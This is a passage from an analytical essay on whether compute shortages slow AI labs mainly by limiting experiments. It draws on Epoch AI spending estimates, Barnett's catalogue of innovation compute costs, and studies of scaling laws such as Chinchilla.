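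Next they took the number of operations behind each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula given earlier. DeepSeek-V3 is a good check on this step because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek trained in FP8, a low-precision number format for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1,513 trillion operations per second. At 23% utilization, near the middle of their range, the formula gives 2.6 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported for pre-training.

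The close match is partly luck. The same run could cost from $2.6 million to $12 million, depending on utilization (15 to 35%) and price ($1.50 to $3).

Denain and Wu estimated the uncertainty in the totals with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each draw picked a utilization, a price and, for models whose developers had disclosed too little, a number of operations. They used the same utilization and price for every model within a draw, reasoning that both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. This is cautious, because separate draws for each model would let high and low errors cancel and make the totals look more certain than they are.

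The study is inconsistent about utilization during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The assumed range is 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that part of training about three times as expensive.

The table gives the central estimates. The last three columns follow from the shares.

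| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Other R&D | Other R&D per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million | $3.40 |

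At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's R&D budget would rent about 12,000 chips continuously for a year, and MiniMax's about 8,000. One test at a tenth of the scale of GPT-4.5 would have cost around $40 million, more than either company spent on all its final runs. Even if either company had spent its whole R&D budget on testing, it would have paid for only a handful of these near-frontier experiments.

Based on the table, OpenAI outspent Z.ai roughly 18 to 1 on final runs and 24 to 1 on other R&D, and outspent MiniMax roughly 15 to 1 and 41 to 1. Both smaller companies were further behind on other R&D, which includes experiments, as one would expect if labs with little compute prioritize their final runs. But the difference for Z.ai is well within the error of the estimates, and MiniMax may have needed less exploration because it could copy what worked elsewhere, as Denain and Wu suggest.

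### What else is in the remainder

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training from the final runs but still counts the research behind Hailuo in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used 32.7% of R&D compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

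The March study's total of $141 million for MiniMax's R&D compute also conflicts with a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending, which gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The March total is supposed to cover those quarters and the last quarter of 2024, so the two figures can't both be right. If the true total is higher than $141 million, MiniMax's share for final runs is lower than 22.6%.

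Z.ai's R&D total is probably too low as well, because it covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns and uses for research. Denain and Wu think most of the company's R&D ran on rented machines. Counting the owned hardware would raise the total and lower the share spent on final runs.

A more basic difficulty is that "other R&D" includes generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models as well as running experiments. None of the three companies reports these items separately. Still, for OpenAI's experiments to have cost less than its final runs, the other items would have had to make up nearly 90% of its "other R&D" spending. For MiniMax the threshold is about 70%, which is more plausible for a company that makes a lot of synthetic data.

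Finally, ratios of spending overstate ratios of operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the efficiency of its final runs, $9.40 of other R&D for each dollar of final runs would mean only 4.7 operations in other R&D for each operation in final runs. For MiniMax, the figure would be 1.7 under the same assumption. The better unit depends on the question. Spending tracks fairly well the chip-hours that a lab short of chips has to divide, while operations are closer to the amount of testing that gets done.

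Kevin Xu heard from some Chinese labs of a 3:1:1 compute split between research, pre-training and post-training, which leaves a larger share for training than any of these estimates. The labs may have counted runs that never led to a release as pre-training or post-training, while Epoch AI would put those runs in the remainder.

### What DeepSeek left out of its $5.576 million

DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, that the $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Gregory Allen later described the same omission to Congress. The figure covers 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek calculated it from an assumed rental price, so it is not what the company paid for its cluster.

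DeepSeek has not published how it divides its R&D compute. If its split matched those of the three companies, all the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million (at MiniMax's share) and $58 million (at OpenAI's). This is only a rough estimate, because those shares cover a company's whole year rather than a single model.

The $5.6 million figure leaves out the experiments DeepSeek needed to develop its training method, so it understates the cost of entering frontier AI when policy arguments use it for that purpose. A lab that already knew the method could perhaps repeat the run for about that much.

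### Serving users with the same chips

Experiments and final training runs share the compute left over from serving models to users, and how much is left varies a lot between companies. The figures for 2024 and for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from the two Epoch AI breakdowns already described. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion in cloud compute spending, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the company's compute as divided about evenly between R&D and inference.

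| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

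Serving took about two-thirds of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending between 2024 and 2025. Spending on R&D compute still grew by more than half, so researchers had more compute, but far less than they would have had if usage had stayed flat. The table understates the compute used to serve OpenAI's models because it leaves out what Microsoft spends to run them in its own products. Epoch AI thinks including that would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%.

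Z.ai uses a twentieth of its compute to serve users, while Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lin Junyang, uses most of its compute to serve customers. Chinese labs therefore face different compute problems. When Z.ai ran short of compute for experiments in early 2025, it had almost no serving compute to divert, whereas Qwen could in principle have given its researchers much more by turning customers away.

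Anthropic's IPO filing, published in October 2026, gives the best recent view of a leading lab's spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and an estimated less than a third on serving customers. If everything else counts as R&D, that is about $6 billion for R&D in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. These figures don't show how Anthropic divided its R&D compute between experiments and final training runs.

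Demand then outgrew supply. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If usage jumps in the meantime, a company can turn users away, take chips from its researchers, or pay a premium for whatever capacity is still on the market. Anthropic bought a lot of capacity at a premium. Its compute bill rose 77% in the third quarter to $9.9 billion, of which $5 billion was for capacity on short-term commitments, which the company said costs "significantly more" than comparable compute on long contracts. Anthropic buys such capacity "during periods of high demand", according to the filing as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

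The short-term compute was expensive. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts revenue at 1.72 times compute spending for the quarter, down from 2.08 times the quarter before. In its filing, Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company could have avoided some of the premium by using its researchers' chips to serve customers. It paid instead, which suggests that it thought the research was worth more than the premium, although it may also have feared losing customers whatever it did with those chips.

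When rich labs buy more compute, they can raise its price for other buyers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by around 30% that year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. After such a rise, a university group or startup with a fixed budget can buy about 23% fewer hours, even if export rules stay the same. These buyers probably use most of their GPU-hours for experiments, since they seldom have a large final training run to cut instead.

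Serving customers takes compute from research, but it also pays for more compute. Anthropic brought in $17 billion in the third quarter, and without that income it could not have signed contracts for the chips it expects to use in 2027 and 2028. A lab that can't buy more chips at any price gets much less from its revenue. It can hire people or buy data, but its researchers still lose the use of every chip that serves customers.

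### Compute by company

Dollar budgets are hard to compare across years because chips keep getting better, so Epoch AI's chip explorer estimates capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a company's chips in total peak speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. These totals cover research, training and inference.

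The ranking of the top labs is uncertain. The 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, mainly because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for OpenAI is better founded because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years.

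If the leaked minutes are accurate and DeepSeek had roughly 20,000 H-series chips, OpenAI had about 85 times as much compute several months earlier. That ratio is near the top of the range Lin gave in Beijing.

The gap is probably still growing in absolute terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. Even if these companies used only a tenth of their compute for experiments, each would spend far more on them than MiniMax or Z.ai spent on all R&D in the periods Denain and Wu studied.

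### Why a large share does not settle the question

These budgets don't show whether a chip shortage would slow research mainly through lost experiments. If 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to something other than final runs, most of any cut seems likely to fall there. But how much progress the lab would lose depends on the value of its lowest-priority experiments and of the last increase in the size of its final run.

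The share of a budget spent on experiments is an average, while their marginal value is the extra progress from one more dollar spent on them. A sensible lab divides its money so that another dollar would bring the same progress whether it went to experiments or final training runs, and the resulting split could be 90 to 10 or 10 to 90. OpenAI's budget is evidence that the company values experiments highly, because it kept paying for them after spending more than $4 billion on other R&D, when it could have bought a much larger final run instead. But it is not evidence that another dollar of experiments would bring more progress than another dollar of training.

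A simple formula shows when the share would matter. Suppose that

progress = Tᵃ × Xᵇ

where T is spending on the final run, X is spending on experiments, and a and b measure how strongly progress responds to each. An extra dollar raises progress by a fraction a/T if it goes to the final run and b/X if it goes to experiments. The two are equal when T/X = a/b, so a lab that divides its budget well will spend in proportion to a and b. Now treat all of OpenAI's other R&D as experiments, and let a and b add up to 1. Its budget then implies that a is about 0.1 and b about 0.9. Halving the experiments would cost 47% of progress, and halving the final run only 6%. A shortage that halved both would do nearly all its damage through the experiments.

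In that world, the claim that shortages work mainly through experiments is correct, and the budget share is good evidence for it. The result comes from the formula, however, which assumes that each halving of experiments costs the same fraction of progress, however many or few the lab runs. Suppose instead that any working model requires $4 billion of tests and that further tests add nothing. The lab would still spend most of its money on experiments, yet another dollar of them would be worthless and every extra dollar should go to the final run. The accounts would look the same in both cases. (Economists who model research have to choose between such formulas, and they use budget ratios like Epoch AI's to fill in the numbers.)

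Labs may also not divide their budgets as neatly as this reasoning requires. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. A company that rents a cluster all year has to use it in the other months too, and experiments are the obvious choice even if each one is worth little. The share of spending outside final runs therefore depends partly on when those runs take place. Growth also raises that share, because a fast-growing lab is always testing ideas for models larger than the ones it is releasing. Some of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 must have gone into models that came out after March 2025, when Epoch AI's count of final runs stops.

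The same caution applies to comparisons between spending on chips and spending on people. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much in the first half of the year. These ratios don't show whether adding chips would have helped more than adding researchers.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues roughly that OpenAI had the money for a bigger final run in 2025 but held back because it had not done enough testing. The company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, but GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

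According to Epoch AI, most language models until 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made additional post-training so effective that a lab could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have improved performance further by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have had to test them at that size first, and Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the compute or time for those experiments, or enough suitable training data.

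If this is right, a shortage of experiment compute limited the size of the final run at one of the world's richest labs. The two uses of compute would also be hard to separate, since a big run isn't worth doing until enough tests have shown how to do it. However, the account is an outside inference, and there are other possible reasons for the small run. OpenAI was in a hurry to answer competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Epoch AI itself expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had learned how to scale up post-training. If so, the final run in 2025 was small because that technique was at an early stage, not because OpenAI had a lasting preference for experiments.

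## How much compute it took to develop known innovations

OpenAI spent heavily on R&D compute outside its final runs, but its budget doesn't show how much of that compute its discoveries needed. In the July 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that are now standard. Many of the amounts were small, which is the strongest evidence against the view that a chip shortage slows a lab by limiting its experiments. If good ideas need few chips, a lab short of chips can still develop them, and its main disadvantage will be smaller final runs.

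### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett started from two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these models or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including models trained for ablations. Where he could, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

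The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 used a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100. At the efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for an H800, the same work would take 32 to 80 GPU-hours today and cost at most $160 at $2 per GPU-hour. FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations on hardware about as fast as two or three H100s.

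Developing ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the data needed for training among many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware with the peak speed of about 50 H100s. Because ZeRO produces mathematically the same model as the method it replaces, its developers could test it with only a few training steps on a large cluster. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, eight of them for this reason.

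Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible under a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also inferred that US-led export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for current innovations.

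However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 per year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 per year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and the median hardware will match about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

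### Newer innovations took much more

The finding that about half would have survived is an average over a decade of rapid growth. Sorting Barnett's entries by date and comparing them with GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, gives a different result.

| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number within a cap of 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 22 | 17 |
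| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

One of the eight innovations from 2024 comes close to the cap, at 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. The other seven took at least 30 times the cap. The hardware result is no better a guide to recent work, because only 23 entries have a hardware figure and the latest is from November 2023.

But Chinese labs have far more compute than these caps would allow. At $2 per H800-hour, the 10²⁴ operations projected for 2028 would cost between $1.6 million and $4 million. In the year that Denain and Wu studied, Z.ai spent about $189 million on R&D compute outside its final runs, enough for roughly 50 to 120 projects of that size. A lab like Z.ai can afford to develop almost any single innovation in the catalogue. If a compute shortage slows its research, the more likely reason is that it has to pay for many projects at once, including the ones that fail.

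### The missing failures

All the experiments in the catalogue total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training run. On H800s they would cost between $2.4 million and $6 million. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, which is around a thousand times as much. Even MiniMax spent about 20 to 45 times the cost of the catalogue's experiments in a year.

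Some of that gap comes from synthetic data and unreleased models. Much of the rest probably comes from failed ideas, tuning and checks at larger scale, most of which never appear in the paper that introduces a successful method. Barnett acknowledges this and calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute required. Researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

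This is a fair reply, but it applies better to wasted compute than to compute spent searching for ideas that work. A careful team can drop an oversized sweep without losing anything, but it still has to test ideas that fail, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will.

The cap results would still hold after a fairly large correction for failures. If every innovation took ten times the published compute, the number within the GPT-2 cap would fall from 21 to 15. At a hundred times, it would fall to 12, including the nine that used negligible compute. The count changes slowly because the compute figures in the catalogue span more than five orders of magnitude.

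The inference about export controls is weaker, because all of a lab's attempts, including the failures, draw on the same compute budget. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab needs ten improvements for its next model, one idea in ten works, and testing an idea fully takes 10²³ operations, about as much as the compute-heavy entries from 2024. Testing all 100 ideas fully would take 10²⁵ operations, three times DeepSeek-V3's pre-training run. If the lab could recognize each failure after a tenth of the full test, it would need only 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of that run. The harm from a chip shortage therefore depends on how early a team can tell that an idea is failing, and published papers contain almost no information about that.

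### Other gaps in the count

Labs also have to check an innovation before they adopt it, and two pairs of entries in Barnett's catalogue show roughly how much compute this takes. OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²² operations to develop fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply missing text inside a passage. DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10²² on its own validation. For multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, DeepSeek's experiments took a little under half as much compute as Meta's original ones. A lab that copies published methods still needs experiment compute, although it avoids spending compute on the ideas that failed elsewhere.

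The catalogue leaves out closed labs, which often work at the largest scales and publish little about their methods. It also leaves out post-training and the earlier research each paper built on. Post-training has generally used less compute than pre-training, so including it might have lowered the typical compute figure, but Barnett notes that this may change as labs use more compute for reinforcement learning.

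Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains that its experiments and extrapolations can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These are the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both gains grow with scale. If only these two innovations were counted, one would fall on each side of the GPT-2 cap. The Transformer is among the least compute-intensive entries in Barnett's catalogue, while Chinchilla took about 2,600 times as much compute and exceeds the cap about 50-fold.

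### Methods from labs with fewer chips

People often cite four methods developed or scaled up at DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples of what labs can do with limited compute. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), took a DeepSeek team months to get working, according to Liang Wenfeng. A language model normally stores data about every earlier token so that it can refer back to it, and MLA compresses this data to use much less memory.

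Barnett estimates that the published MLA experiments used 1.6 × 10²³ operations. They would have taken roughly two to four days on the 10,000 or so A100 chips that Liang's hedge fund owned in 2023. The work took months, so the team may have run many trials that it never reported, or it may have spent most of its time thinking and programming. A shortage of chips is a plausible motive for the project, because MLA lets the same chips serve more users and handle longer texts.

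DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The usual approach at the time trained a second model to estimate how well the first should do on each task. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. This saves the memory and compute that the second model would need, which a lab with few chips has an obvious reason to want. Barnett has no compute figure for GRPO because it is part of post-training. DeepSeek still uses GRPO, with settings close to its earlier ones, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on its latest generation of models.

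Keller Jordan and collaborators, not Moonshot, introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024 and showed that it worked well on small models. Muon evens out each update to a model's weights so that a few directions don't dominate. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that the advantage shrank on larger models with more data because some weights grew too large. They fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero, and by adjusting the size of the updates.

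Liu and colleagues at Moonshot compared Muon with AdamW, the standard optimizer, on models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% of the compute for the same performance, even though it used settings tuned for AdamW. The team also trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in three ways: with AdamW, with the original Muon and with the corrected version. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, all these runs come to about 3 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the search for AdamW's best settings. The team then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and partly trained a copy with AdamW for comparison. Those two runs bring the total to about 10²³ operations, which would cost $160,000 to $400,000 on rented H800s.

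Moonshot's total omits later work to find out how widely Muon applies. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on two larger models, with single runs of up to about 5 × 10²² operations, and found that it matched or beat AdamW. One run with each optimizer on each model would already take about twice the compute in Moonshot's paper. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes an alternative with less overhead, attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. Older training software happened to divide the data among chips in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's model design and method of spreading work across chips kept Muon's extra computation small.

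Moonshot's shortage of chips doesn't explain Muon's invention well, because Moonshot adopted Muon from outside. The shortage may explain why Moonshot was quick to test it, since halving training compute is especially attractive to a lab that can't easily buy more, although every lab would want that saving.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Moonshot design in which three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The remaining layers use DeepSeek's MLA. The design cuts memory use by up to 75% and generates text up to six times as fast when the input is a million tokens long.

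The team ran its ablations on a model with 653 million active parameters and 38.8 billion tokens of text. It then compared the new design with MLA at five sizes, up to 1.7 billion active parameters, and found a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. Finally, *Kimi Linear* (2025) compares four versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Together, these tests took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly as much as training the released model on 5.7 trillion tokens. The smaller tests were enough to choose the design, but the last comparison, which showed that it beat full attention in a realistic model, took over ten times as much compute.

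The Moonshot team says it was motivated by the rising cost of running models that reason at length or act as agents, and does not mention a shortage of chips. Moonshot has since used the design in its largest models. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, traces several features of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, back to Kimi Linear. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But that figure also reflects other changes to the architecture, the data and the training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the new attention layers contributed.

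### What DeepSeek left untested in V4

DeepSeek is still introducing new methods. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and DeepSeek trained most of it with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. V4 also has a new attention design that, on million-token inputs, uses about a quarter as much computation per token and a tenth as much memory as V3.2.

*DeepSeek-V4* ends by acknowledging that the architecture is more complicated than its designers would like. To reduce risk, they kept many components that they had validated only "preliminarily", and they plan to investigate more thoroughly which ones are essential. That would normally mean removing components one at a time from a fairly large model, which takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek also used two techniques to keep the training run stable, but didn't understand well why they worked.

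This fits Liang's reported remark that DeepSeek could force through a very large run but could not do enough research beforehand. A shortage of experiment compute may have left the team with more ideas than it could test at large scale. But a deadline would have had the same effect, and richer labs may well release models with untested parts too and publish less about it.

### Does scarcity breed invention?

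Some argue that scarcity helps research because a lab short of chips gains more from each efficiency improvement, so its researchers look harder for them and find some that a richer lab would have missed. Epoch AI cites MLA and GRPO as evidence of great research taste at labs with little compute. Barnett also thinks it plausible that strict caps would push researchers toward innovations that take less compute to develop.

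All four methods save compute, as expected if the argument is right. MLA and Kimi Linear save it when a model generates text, and GRPO and Muon save it during training. But large companies also have strong reasons to save compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on serving compute in 2025, so a method that cut this by 10% would have saved it $800 million a year, compared with about $5 million for MiniMax. The argument therefore depends on some Chinese labs being unable to get more chips at any price, which makes the chips they have worth more to them than the market price.

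A chip shortage could also change the direction of research without increasing the amount. A lab might put its best people on memory-saving attention and give up work that needs larger experiments. Its published inventions would look impressive, but outsiders would not see what it had abandoned. A list of clever efficiency methods therefore does not refute the claim that a shortage slows research overall.

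These cases also lack a comparison group. People picked them because they succeeded, and a fair test would include the many labs with few chips that invented nothing of note. It would also include efficiency methods inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which outsiders mostly can't see. DeepSeek itself was short of compute only by American standards, since it had access to one of the largest clusters in China when it began this work. If scarcity were the main cause, universities with a handful of GPUs should have done better still. (Epoch AI grants that major innovations may not have needed much compute but finds it telling that compute-rich labs produced them anyway.)

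The cases show that labs with much less compute than OpenAI can develop and confirm methods that other developers adopt, but not whether the same people would have found more with ten times the chips. One entry in Barnett's catalogue suggests that the people may matter more than the scarcity of chips. Rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each token's position in a text, came from a Chinese company in February 2021, about 20 months before the US chip controls began, and took only about 10²⁰ operations. Its lead inventor, Jianlin Su, later joined Moonshot and is an author of the Muon and Kimi Linear papers.

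## Whether small experiments predict what works at large scale

Most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue were first tested in experiments far smaller than the models that now use them. If small experiments reliably showed which ideas work best in large models, a lab with few chips could test all its ideas at small scale and lose little. But the lab could test hundreds of ideas and still build its final run around bad choices if small-scale results are often misleading.

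If a small test understates how much an idea helps but still shows that it helps, the error does no harm, because the lab adopts the idea anyway. A test that ranks two ideas in the wrong order does more harm, because the lab then drops the better one.

### Gains that grow with scale

A new method's compute-equivalent gain can vary with scale. If the gain is f(C), the new method needs C ÷ f(C) units of compute to match the old method with C units. Suppose the new method needs 500 units to match the old method with 1,000, and 10,000 units to match it with 100,000. Then f(1,000) is 2 and f(100,000) is 10. A lab with only enough compute for the smaller comparison would estimate the gain at 2.

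In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its average error in predicting text). The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range.

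All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9, but multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7. Four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gave a combined gain of 1.33, while multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.55. A lab that tested each change alone and multiplied the results would overestimate the combined gain almost threefold.

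A gain below 10 leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The team fitted these curves, in which C is the number of training operations and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

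Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^0.28. It nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, where the Transformer's gain reaches 352. The Chinchilla rule multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

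The total is very rough. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and at 40 tokens per parameter the largest run took at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, although the Transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of the total. The LSTM had one layer, which beat two in the team's tests. But researchers have published little about how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

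Even so, researchers could have chosen the Transformer from a small experiment, though they would have misjudged the size of the gain. Its eightfold lead was already visible in tiny models, and the team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The results for the smaller changes support small-scale testing even more clearly. When the team reversed the four post-2017 changes at once, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. The advantage of the AdamW optimizer over an older one did not grow with scale either. A lab could measure gains like these on small models and expect them to hold at larger scale. A method that does worse than its alternatives at small scale but better at large scale would be a much bigger problem for a lab that can't run large tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise that possibility but give no example.

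Some methods help more at larger scale, which also weakens the claim that a chip shortage hurts labs mainly by limiting their experiments. If the gains from the next major method grow with scale as the Transformer's did, a lab whose final training run is a tenth the size of another lab's will get only about half as much gain from it, however many experiments it runs.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found instead that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

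"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used small training runs to predict that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, would have performed better with fewer parameters and more data. The paper tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tasks. By then developers had trained several very large models, including GPT-3, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

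Many of Kaplan's runs had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The mistake is nearly invisible at small scale. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the two rules perform equally well at about 10¹⁹ operations. Hoffmann's rule has a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². (How many developers really followed Kaplan's rule is unclear.)

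But small models could have given the right answer. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the methods behind it one by one. They measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as Cᵃ. Each row of the table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

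| Method | Exponent a | Growth in best model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

The three corrections that mattered all fix errors that are larger in smaller models. Leaving out the last layer understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, was so long that the smallest models should have finished training before it ended. The tuning sweep took about as much compute as the experiments used to fit the rule, but dropping learning-rate decay saved a similar amount.

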